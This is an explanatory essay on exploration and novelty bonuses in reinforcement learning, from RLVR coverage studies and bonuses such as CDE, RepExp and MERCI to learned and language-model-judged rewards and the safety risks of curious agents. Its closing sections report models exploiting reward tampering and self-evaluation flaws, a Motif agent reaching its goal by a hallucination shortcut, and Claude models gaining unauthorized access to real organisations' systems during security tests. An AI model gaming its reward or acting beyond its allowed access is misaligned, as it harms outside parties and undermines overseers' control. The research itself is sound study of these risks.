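The base model is the model before reinforcement learning. If it gives the only good answer a probability of 0.1 per cent and the best policy gives that answer nearly 100 per cent, C is about 1,000. This is roughly how many answers the base model has to generate to get a good one.

A simple method that checks everything it generates can need about C checks. Adding an exploration bonus to the training objective can remove this dependence on C, keeping the number of checks manageable even when coverage is poor. However, nobody knows how to do the resulting calculation in a reasonable time.

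Foster and colleagues prove that this difficulty is partly unavoidable. In the worst case, a method must generate about C answers unless it checks a large share of all possible answers or searches an exponentially large space of model settings. The proof uses a single hidden good answer, which the model must find before it can learn anything about it.

The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many answers from the base model but checks only those whose features differ enough from the ones already checked. It then uses the results to estimate the reward and choose among further samples. It needs few checks, and the number of answers it generates grows with C about as slowly as the theory allows. Looking for novelty can therefore save a lot of checking, which matters if each check takes days in a laboratory, but it can't make up for a base model that almost never produces a good answer.

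Exploration can take less computation if a method explores one step at a time. In the 20-choice task, C is about a million for the whole sequence but only 2 for each choice. Under extra assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that the computation needed for step-by-step exploration depends on the smaller number. All these proofs concern a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed. Training adjusts only how the model uses those features.

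### Whether training goes beyond the base model

If coverage is so important, reinforcement learning might only make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their trained versions many tries at each problem. The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version.

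Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues took 25 hard school mathematics problems that the base model had answered correctly at least once and read its solutions. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The base model was also fairly likely to write the solutions that trained models wrote.

First-try success can rise while coverage falls. Suppose, for example, that a model solves each of two problems 1 per cent of the time. Training raises the rate on one problem to 90 per cent and lowers it on the other to 0.01 per cent. Average success on the first try rises from 1 to 45 per cent, but average success within 256 tries falls from 92 to 51 per cent.

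According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses occur on problems where correct solutions are rare. Training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it has sampled a right one.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but dispute what this implies. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so more training on it can't improve the 256-try score but can make the model's solutions more alike. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its first-try success on two hard tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while its success within 256 tries fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

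Although the average doesn't show it, they also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while more went from solvable to unsolved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, the rate of success within 256 tries rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The model could learn from these failures because each wrong answer earned −1, which made it less likely, whereas GRPO would have given the whole group a score of zero.

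Training doesn't always reduce coverage. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. First-try success rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and success within 256 tries rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They still conclude that training mostly helped the model choose among solutions it could already produce, since at the start it could solve nearly all the problems within 256 tries.

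First tries can also improve without a loss of variety. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) let a 4-billion-parameter base model write the solutions but replaced about 4 per cent of its tokens with the trained model's choices. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the first-try gain. Within 256 tries, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model.

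These findings are a reason to preserve variety during training. They don't show that doing so requires a novelty bonus, since shorter training or a different choice of problems might work as well.

### Three bonuses for reasoning

Researchers have tested several bonuses directly. Each needs a definition of novelty for text and a way to stop the model from earning the bonus by writing nonsense, which is the equivalent of an agent watching the noisy television.

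Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They sorted solutions into cells according to an overall summary of each text, but most landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were little use. They turned instead to the model's own surprise. For a solution with T tokens,

B = −(1/T) × (sum of the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities)

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

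Here r is the task reward, α scales the bonus, κ limits its size and ω is a weight that shrinks during training. For example, if κ is 4, ω is 1 and wrong answers earn −1, an unusual correct solution can earn at most 1.25 and an unusual wrong one at most −0.75. With the bonus, surprising correct answers earn the most and confident mistakes the least, but a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one.

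With Qwen3-4B-Base, the bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 48.2 per cent under GRPO to 50.6 per cent. When Dai and colleagues kept the bonus's weight constant, the average stayed at 48.2 per cent. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly, much as Byrnes imagines developers switching off a curiosity drive.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, define novelty by what happens inside the model. Their method, RepExp, averages the model's final-layer activity over a solution to get a list of numbers, h. For a group of solutions with lists h₁ to hₖ, the bonus for solution i is

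bonus = hᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ hᵢ, where Σ = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₖhₖᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. This is called an elliptical bonus. If seven of eight solutions have the same list and the eighth points in a completely different direction, the seven get a bonus of about 1/7 each and the eighth gets about 1. The bonus resembles a count, except that it compares a solution only with others in the same group, not with everything the model has written before.

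Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with this bonus and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The model solved as many problems within 80 tries as the GRPO version did within 256. The bonus mostly helped when the model had many tries and slightly reduced success when it had few.

The third method, MERCI, revives counting. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, estimate how often the model has reached a similar point in a text by means of random coin flips. Each time the model reaches that point, the program draws new values of +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict them. Since it can't predict a coin flip, the best it can do is output the average of the values it has seen. After one visit the square of that average is 1, and after n visits it is about 1/n. The bonus for a solution is

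bonus = √(sum of the estimated 1/n over selected tokens ÷ length of the solution)

MERCI compares a solution's exploration bonus with those of the other solutions in the group, then adds the result to GRPO's score for that solution. It caps the change at a fixed fraction of the original score. Its filters discard isolated spikes in the bonus and text unrelated to the problem, such as pointless repetition or rare characters that serve only to raise the bonus.

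On six sets of mathematics problems, MERCI raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy by about two points over GRPO. It also helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write database queries.

| Bonus | Model | Training it was added to | Result without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE | Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 48.2% and 50.6%, average of four tests |
| RepExp | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 256 tries and 80 tries for the same success on AIME 2024 |
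| MERCI | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 40.5% and 42.2%, average of six tests |
| MERCI | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 42.2% and 44.9%, average of six tests |

The gains from bonuses are real but modest, and some of the more striking ones come from very few problems. On AIME 2024, CDE raised the rate of success within 16 tries from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent, a difference of two problems.

### When a bonus hurts

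Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) got a less favourable result in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* when they added RND's bonus directly to the reward. The solutions became more varied, but accuracy in mathematics fell slightly and the model did worse on tests of general knowledge. They explain that the reward covers only a small part of what a language model knows. A model could forget much of what it knows outside mathematics and still earn full reward, so training cannot detect or correct the loss.

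Their solution, ExpDis, separates the model that explores from the model that people will use:

1. Train an explorer with the novelty bonus.
2. Keep only its correct solutions, discard repetitive or overlong ones, and save the shortest for each problem.
3. Train a fresh copy of the starting model, the student, to imitate at most 500 of these solutions.
4. Continue training the student on correctness alone.

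The student beat a model that was trained for four times as many steps without a bonus. Replacing RND's bonus with other novelty bonuses also worked. The setup resembles MetaCURE's explorer and exploiter, except that here developers can discard the explorer. The student never receives a reward for novelty, but it learns from solutions that such a reward helped produce.

The restrictions that keep these bonuses under control also limit what the model can discover. Punjwani and Goldblum give the bonus only for correct solutions, because otherwise their explorer learned to write "novel garbage". MERCI caps the bonus's effect at a fraction of each solution's score. When every solution in a group is wrong, those scores are all zero, so the bonus has no effect. Neither method therefore rewards the model for trying something new on problems it never solves. They can help with those problems only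 indirectly, by preserving a wider range of approaches on problems the model can already solve.

RepExp has no such restriction, so it still favours unusual attempts when all of them are wrong. CDE also does this if wrong answers earn −1, but not if they earn 0, because its bonus is then capped at zero.

### Scale and cheaper alternatives

All of these training experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Tuyls and colleagues leave larger training runs to future work. In a separate test without training, they used RepExp to pick a varied set of solutions from a large pool, and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. RepExp gave the weakest models no benefit or made them worse, but it almost always helped the strongest. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it cut the number of solutions they had to check by more than half on four of the tests.

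The saving was much larger for proteins. Random selection needed 240 candidate sequences on average to find one that a structure-prediction program rated plausible, while RepExp needed about seven. As the theory predicts, RepExp reduced the number of candidates that had to be checked, but the model still had to generate 2,048 for each prompt. This result doesn't settle whether larger models need the bonus in training, since they may detect novelty better but also solve more problems without the bonus.

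Simpler changes to training often have an effect similar to that of a bonus. DAPO, a published variant of GRPO, loosens a limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, so rare tokens become more likely only slowly, even when they lead to success. Raising the limit speeds this up. In the MERCI experiments, DAPO without a bonus averaged 42.2 per cent, the same as GRPO with one. DAPO includes several other changes, so the higher limit may not explain the whole improvement. Adding MERCI to DAPO also raised the average by a further 2.7 points.

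MERCI's database test had similar results. On queries for unfamiliar databases, the untrained model succeeded within 16 tries 94.6 per cent of the time. Training with GRPO reduced this to 82.9 per cent, and adding the MERCI bonus raised it only to 85.6. DAPO reached 87.2 per cent without the bonus and 88.5 with it. Switching from GRPO to DAPO therefore recovered more of the loss than adding the bonus to GRPO did.

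Other adjustments helped less. Yue and colleagues increased the number of solutions per problem from 8 to 32, which improved coverage slightly, but the trained model's coverage stayed below the base model's. Making the trained model's choices more random also did not close the gap.

*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) changes the scores instead. It shifts credit towards surprising solutions, within limits, while keeping scores positive for correct solutions and negative for wrong ones. This improved coverage. In practice the method is close to a capped bonus, although it keeps the total credit for each problem about the same.

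When a model never solves a problem, giving it an easier starting point addresses the difficulty more directly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called R³, which starts the model near the end of a worked solution and gradually moves the starting point back. In the 20-choice task, an agent choosing at random with only the last three choices left would succeed once in eight tries on average. Another method first rewards a program for each test it passes, and later rewards it only for passing all of them. Designers need a worked solution for the first method and a set of partial tests for the second.

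*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared task reward alone with task reward plus a bonus in a model that searches for information. The bonus went to any attempt that retrieved a set of paragraphs no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. Training on task reward alone expanded the model's abilities more. The comparison is not quite fair, because a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000. But the base model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left little for a bonus to add.

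### What published training recipes use

According to Yang and colleagues, exploration in current training comes mainly from choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Designers adjust the randomness with a temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more or less common, and sometimes with an entropy term. The entropy term is optional, since strong results exist both with and without it.

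Novelty bonuses are much less common. Yang and colleagues list them as separate research methods, including CDE and MERCI, and found no study comparing them on a shared benchmark. Other papers describe different steps in well-known recipes. DeepSeek-R1, which made this form of training famous, learned from checked answers in groups of 16. Its developers also collected correct solutions from a version trained by reinforcement learning, trained the base model on them, and then ran reinforcement learning again. The smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger ones that had already had such training. For Nemotron-3, NVIDIA trained specialist teacher models in different subjects and trained a student model on their feedback.

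Some researchers still use bonuses. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a method for tasks without a single checkable answer, includes RepExp's bonus as an option with a weight of 0.1. Novelty bonuses are also optional in published training more generally. They have improved small models, but developers have trained strong reasoning models with recipes whose known exploration comes from other sources. A survey could miss a bonus in a particular company's recipe, and the developers of the leading closed models don't publish their full rewards.

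## Novelty terms that are learned, written by a model or built into a search program

Counting only the hand-written bonuses in training recipes misses intermediate cases. A preference for novelty can also come from an automatic search over rewards, from using a language model to judge what is worth trying, or from a software rule for choosing which attempts to build on. Whether curiosity terms are disappearing depends on whether these cases are counted as curiosity terms.

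### Rewards found by an outer loop

The simulated bird that looked for worms got its novelty reward from a search over two weights. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* replaces the two weights with a neural network. At each step, the network reads everything that has happened in an agent's life so far, including the task rewards, and outputs a number. Training works like this:

1. Draw a task at random and start an agent with a random policy.
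2. Let the agent act, and update its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the network's numbers as its only reward.
3. After several updates, work out how a small change to the reward network would have changed the agent's behaviour, and whether that would have brought in more task reward over the rest of its life.
4. Adjust the reward network accordingly and carry on. When the life ends, discard the agent, keep the reward network and start again.

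The third step uses the chain rule:

change in η ∝ G × (∂ log π / ∂θ) × (∂θ / ∂η)

Here η stands for the reward network's weights, θ for the agent's weights, π for the probability the agent gave to its action, and G for the task reward over the rest of its life. The last factor measures how the reward changed the agent, and the middle factor measures how that change affected the action. A second network estimates G, because a life can include thousands of updates.

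In one test, the agent had a lifetime of 200 episodes in a set of rooms, with an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and after that to go straight back to it. A count-based bonus and the prediction bonus from Pathak and colleagues both kept encouraging the agent to go elsewhere after it had found the goal.

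In another test, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with the exact values fixed for each life. The learned reward led the agent to A and C in the first few episodes, and then back to whichever was better. It discouraged B throughout. A count-based bonus would also have rewarded trying B, which starts out just as unfamiliar, even though nothing the agent could learn about B would make it the best choice. The learned reward therefore behaved more like the value of information than like a general novelty bonus.

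Nobody wrote a novelty term for these agents, so the result supports Byrnes's guess that a search over reward functions would produce one. But RL², which passes on a trained policy instead of a reward, did better in the same tests. Each new agent trained with the learned reward started from scratch, which is the situation where Byrnes thinks curiosity is necessary. An advantage of the learned reward over RL² was that it still worked when the researchers swapped the agent's controls or gave it a different learning algorithm.

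In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for short computer programs instead of network weights. They limited each program to seven operations, which left about 52,000 candidates, and tried half of them. The best one had five operations. It learns to predict the agent's action from what the agent sees, and gives a reward when the prediction changes sharply from one step to the next.

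This is weaker evidence that curiosity emerges from task reward, because the first round of the search scored programs by how many different cells the agent visited. The designers had put a preference for novelty into the score. A separate search, scored on a moon-landing task, looked for the best way to combine curiosity with task reward. When the curiosity reward is small, the formula it found is roughly

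combined reward ≈ (1 − t/T) × curiosity reward + (t/T) × task reward

where t is the current step and T is the length of the agent's life. The agent starts with curiosity alone and ends with almost nothing but task reward, much like the bonuses that HyperX's designers fade out by hand.

On two simulated robots, the programs did about as well as published bonuses and clearly better than constant or random ones. This doesn't show that the programs beat ordinary training on task reward, because with a curiosity reward of zero, the same formula multiplies the task reward by t/T, so the comparison agents had very little to learn from early on.

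*Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development* (Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose learned term affects its choice of actions but doesn't change the reward. One half of the agent learns how much reward each action gives, and the other half, the motivation network, outputs a "motivation" to take particular actions. The agent's choices are an equal mixture of the two. The motivation network learns from task reward across many lives.

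On a ten-armed bandit, the motivation network at first spread its motivation over all the arms and later settled on one. In most of the tests, its only input was which arms the agent had pulled, so late in a run it was strengthening a habit. When the arms' payouts were redrawn for each run, the agent averaged 87.7 points over 100 pulls, compared with 72.9 for a standard exploration bonus on the choice of arm and 59.9 for epsilon-greedy. But every method gave exploration half the weight until the last pull, which penalises any rule that never stops exploring. In a separate version where the first arm was nearly always the best, the network pushed the agent towards that arm from the first pull, which is more like instinct than curiosity.

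Other searches keep an existing novelty measure and learn only its weight. In *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ziki (2025) evolves a network that sets the weight on an existing curiosity bonus at every step. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evolves a schedule for the balance between the two rewards. Both methods may spare designers from tuning β, but someone still has to write the bonus.

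Even a broader search can choose only from the options its designers provide. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) gave a search four events it could reward: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. The search set how large the reward for each event was and how quickly it recovered after the event. In the version it selected, only the reward for new views recovers, so the agent is rewarded for the other three events only the first time each occurs in an episode.

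On a task that wasn't part of the search, this reward beat both task reward alone and a hand-written novelty bonus. Still, only 4 of 20 runs with it solved the task, compared with all 20 runs with an older reward whose events were chosen by hand for that task. The search also didn't protect against a shortcut that hadn't been available while it was running.

### Bonuses that come from a language model's judgement

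Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people consider worth doing, so designers can use one to judge what is interesting instead of defining novelty themselves. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called ELLM, in which a language model is given a description of the agent's surroundings and suggests goals, such as chopping a tree. The agent, a separate and much smaller network, receives a reward when a description of what it has just done is close enough in meaning to one of the suggestions.

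In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the agent unlocked about six achievements per episode with no task reward. Agents with RND or other novelty bonuses unlocked fewer than three. The researchers had added many pointless actions to the game, such as trying to drink a tree, and most of the language model's suggestions avoided them. But the model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent got no reward for learning to make one.

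ELLM still contains a hand-written novelty rule, which rewards the agent for each goal only once per episode. When Du and colleagues removed this rule, the agent repeated a few easy goals and stopped exploring widely.

Motif turned out to need a similar rule. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tested it on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that describes many events in short messages. They showed pairs of messages to Llama 2, asked which one was better for the player, and trained a reward network on the answers. The agent's reward for a message is

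reward = network's score for the message ÷ N³

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in that episode. Scores below the median count as zero. The second appearance of "The door opens." is worth an eighth of the first, and the tenth a thousandth.

An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. With task reward added, Motif also made progress on reaching the third and fourth levels of the dungeon. Task reward alone and RND both had a success rate of zero on those tasks. One reason may be that Llama 2 ranked messages about opening doors and finding hidden passages highly, so the agent was rewarded for actions that usually lead to discoveries and didn't have to learn for itself that doors are useful.

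Motif's best-known result should be interpreted more cautiously. The agent succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in a task that required finding a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations and wait until another monster looked like the oracle. It succeeded less often on a version of the task that didn't count hallucinations.

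Without the division by N³, Motif failed on the game-score task. Llama 2 rated armour and weapons highly, but the agent couldn't use them in that version of the game, so it kept going after them indefinitely. This happened because the reward network scores each message on its own, with no record of how many times the agent has seen it.

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) tried to replace the count by asking the language model to prefer exploration. This worked only if the model kept giving new judgements as the agent learned and the reward took the agent's history into account. Performance collapsed when the judgements were collected in advance. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) also collects judgements during training. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward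 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead goes back to a mixture of two rewards, one for unfamiliar states and one for how much a language model judges a state to matter to the task.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model's judgement to choose which tasks the agent practises, rather than to set the reward. A curriculum first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. The language model then labels tasks as interesting or boring, given what the agent can already do, and the program cuts the chance of practising a boring one by a factor of 1,000. The agent earns a reward only for completing its assigned task.

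The researchers tested this in Crafter with 15 interesting tasks, 90 dull variations such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones.

| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 14 | 82 |

The agent learned more kinds of skill without any reward for novelty. Humans still supplied the preference for novelty, both through the text the language model was trained on and through a prompt to have the agent learn as many "interestingly different skills" as possible.

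### Novelty rules in search programs

Systems that look for new algorithms or mathematical constructions often keep the language model's weights fixed. The model rewrites an earlier program, an evaluator scores the result, and a search program selects what to keep and what to show the model next. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes one way to choose the program that the model will rewrite, called the parent. The archive is divided into separate groups, or islands, and the search first picks an island at random. One of its options for choosing a parent there combines each program's performance with a novelty score:

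novelty = 1 / (1 + number of offspring)

A program that has never been a parent gets a novelty score of 1, and one with nine offspring gets 0.1. If the search multiplies this score by performance, a program with a performance of 0.9 and nine offspring gets 0.09. A program with a performance of 0.3 and no offspring gets 0.3, so it is more than three times as likely to be chosen. This works like a count-based bonus, except that it changes which program the model works on instead of rewarding the model. ShinkaEvolve also rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, using another language model to help assess similarity.

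The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to coding agents that rewrite their own code. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so a poor agent can still be the ancestor of a good one. The designers wrote the archive and the selection rule, and the agents can't change either. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole line of descendants is. This is closer to estimating a path's future results than to counting how often the search has tried it.

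It is hard to tell how much the novelty preference itself contributes. *Hyperagents* (2026) includes a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with no archive, in which each new agent becomes the next parent. Without an archive, the system also can't return to a better agent after a bad change, so this comparison measures the value of keeping alternatives in general.

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, using systems that train the model on the problem it is trying to solve. The test kept the archive and added a bonus to the model's training. The bonus depends on how badly a small network predicts the model's next internal state. It applies only where the model picked a token outside its top choices, and its weight shrinks during the run to a minimum above zero. Setting the weight to zero gives the task-only control.

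The bonus improved the average result over three runs on five of six mathematical problems, by up to 18.3 per cent. On the sixth, packing circles into a square, training with the bonus matched the best result already reported. The bonus also improved programs for cleaning up noisy data from single cells, at every model size tested. On two of the mathematical problems, the model wrote more varied programs with the bonus than without it at every stage of training.

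Most of the evidence that bonuses help language models comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the models here had up to 235 billion. The bonus was still useful even with an archive of past attempts and a much larger model. However, there were only three runs, and Feng and colleagues warn that a large prediction error doesn't prove that an idea is new.

### Where the preference for novelty sits

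In the table, "in use" means after training, except for the search programs and CURIO, where it means during the search for a solution.

| Case | Who wrote the preference for novelty? | Does training reward the acting model for it? | Is it still there in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* | Nobody; an outer loop found it from task reward | Yes | No |
| Alet and colleagues | A search that designers first scored on places visited | Yes | No; it has almost faded by the end of training |
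| Sandbrink and colleagues | Nobody; an outer loop found it from task reward | No; it acts on choices directly | Yes, but it turns into habit |
| ELLM and Motif | A language model, plus a hand-written rule against repetition | Yes | No |
| OMNI | A language model, following a designer's prompt | No | No |
| ShinkaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine | Designers, with some help from a language model in ShinkaEvolve | No | Yes, in the search program |
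| CURIO | Designers | Yes | Yes, at a lower weight |

If only a fully hand-written reward for the acting model counts as a curiosity term, CURIO is the only clear example here. ELLM and Motif are partial examples, because they failed without their hand-written rules. Under this definition, the claim that curiosity terms are disappearing looks fairly strong. It looks much weaker if any built-in preference for novelty counts, because a system can still seek novelty through its archive or choice of tasks after designers remove the bonus from the model's reward.

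The "no" entries in the last column also depend on developers freezing an agent's weights before release. If agents kept learning for months or years, as Silver and Sutton propose, a learned or model-written reward could shape them throughout that time.

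## Whether the incentive risk disappears with the bonus

A reward for novelty carries the same danger whether a designer, an automatic search or a language model wrote it. An agent rewarded for finding things out may sacrifice something people care about to find out more. Byrnes thinks this should be obvious, and in an online discussion he was confused to see others treat curiosity in an AI as a good thing.

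### What a bonus can outweigh

Byrnes gives the example of being inside a burning house. The AI cares about his welfare, but it is also curious about what people say and do when they are on fire, so it can't decide whether to save him.

Suppose rescuing someone earns a task reward of 1 and no bonus, while watching earns no task reward but a bonus of 0.6. If the bonus has a weight β of 1, the agent rescues the person (1 against 0.6). If β is 2, it watches (1 against 1.2). The designers rewarded the right action, but the bonus outweighed that reward, so a smaller β would solve the problem.

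A smaller β doesn't help if the designers left something out of the task reward. Suppose there are two routes out of the house, and the reward depends only on whether the man gets out alive. One route burns him badly but shows the agent more of the fire. Both routes earn 1, so a bonus of 0.001 is enough to make the agent choose the one that burns him.

A 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong suggested that AI systems might come to prefer internal rewards to external ones. It argued from psychology that people value internal rewards at least as much as external ones, and that people who solve puzzles for pleasure often do better than people who are paid. The essay treated this preference as a possible sign of human-like general intelligence, not as a danger, but in Byrnes's example it would make a rescue less likely. The analogy with people is weak evidence about AI, though. One reader replied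 that designers can build intrinsic motivation into agents of any size. In ordinary training the designers also fix β, and the psychology doesn't explain how an agent would come to raise it.

Others hope that a curious AI would keep humans around because there is so much to learn from them. Soares replies that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. Results on exploration bonuses support him. A perfect maximizer of surprise prefers a random display to a machine worth inspecting, and a general reward for novelty doesn't favour people over other sources of it. An agent that did find people especially interesting might still want to experiment on them. The hope also depends on the AI having terminal curiosity, which values learning for its own sake. An AI that investigates things only for useful results would lose interest in people once it had nothing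 useful left to learn from them.

### Agents that have to try everything

Removing the bonus removes the conflict in Byrnes's example, but exploration can still be dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that can learn any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. This standard ignores past mistakes, so even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it, as long as no other agent could do better from there.

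"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" considers agents whose behaviour is guaranteed to approach the best possible in any computable environment. It proves that, for any event, such an agent will almost certainly either cause the event or permanently lose any recognisable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to destroy itself. Incapacitation would be a severe loss of ability for an agent in the real world, since even a pen gives a person some means of self-harm. The result also applies when the event is an injury to somebody else.

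The proof relies on the agent never being able to rule out that the next try will bring the maximum reward forever. Suppose it has tried something 50 times and decides to stop. In some computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, the 51st try brings that reward. A guarantee for every computable world has to cover this one, so the agent must try again, and the same argument applies after the 51st try. If each try has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent after 100 tries and at most about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

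A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump from a great height to find out whether it could fly. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly this way, and although it bothered him that he might be missing out, he never tested it.

The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that found such a "heaven" could safely stop exploring. The known asymptotically optimal agents have the same problem even without this assumption. Cohen and colleagues also proved a slightly weaker version of the theorem for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

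One of the agents covered by the weaker version uses Thompson sampling, which adds nothing to the reward. Another, Inq, explores to gain information, with a probability that falls to zero. The risk remains because an agent can explore an unlimited number of times even at a falling rate. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 7 times on average in its first 1,000 steps and 14 times in its first million, and the total grows without limit.

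The theorem shows that an agent can explore recklessly without any reward for novelty. It is also a reason not to require that an agent eventually learn everything. It doesn't predict how today's systems will behave, since nobody has shown that a trained language model is asymptotically optimal, and it doesn't specify when the disaster would happen.

Cohen and colleagues' own proposal is an idealized agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot if the task is flying. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by doing so. This measure of information is designed by hand, but Mentee uses it to decide when to ask for help, not which dangerous thing to try. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. Because the mentor does the exploring, the method is only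 as safe as the mentor.

### When information is no longer worth the effort

An agent that maximizes task reward has no standing reason to seek novelty. In the two-arm problem, it explores once and then stops. Cohen and colleagues give a harder example, in which the agent can never be sure that it has learned everything. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that B gives 1 from the start, a 50 per cent chance that it always gives 0, and a 25 per cent chance, spread over all later steps, that it switches to 1 at some point. The agent's discount factor is 0.9.

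At first, trying B once is worth 0.5875 per step, averaged over the agent's discounted future, compared with 0.5 for always choosing A. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that B will never give one is about 99 per cent, and another try is worth at most 0.455. A Bayes-optimal agent will therefore never try B again, even though B might start giving rewards the next day. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

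A count-based bonus with a large enough weight would bring the agent back to B. Without a bonus, the agent stops when further exploration would reduce its expected reward. This makes the agent safer, but it considers only the reward it would lose. If burns don't lower its reward, it will disregard them when deciding whether to explore, just as it did when choosing a route out of the house.

Exploration can also remain worthwhile for a very long time, even to an agent that doesn't value novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake-eating superintelligence uses up a galaxy to test recipes, and its indifference to novelty wouldn't make anyone living there safer.

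### Information that helps with the task

An agent without a bonus will still look for information, access and chances to experiment when they help with its task. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained simple recurrent networks to survive by finding food in a simulated world. The agents learned to explore in structured ways, remember where food was and plan ahead, much as foraging insects and rodents do.

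The same search for reward can lead an agent to loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games, each with a different flaw that a language model could exploit. In one, the model could tamper with its own reward, and in another it evaluated its own work. In the experiments, models often learned to exploit the flaws although nobody had told them to. A model has to explore to discover a flaw, and the extra reward is then enough to reinforce exploiting it.

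Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases that fit this pattern, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic, the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, except in some cases where they tried to end the task. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked it.

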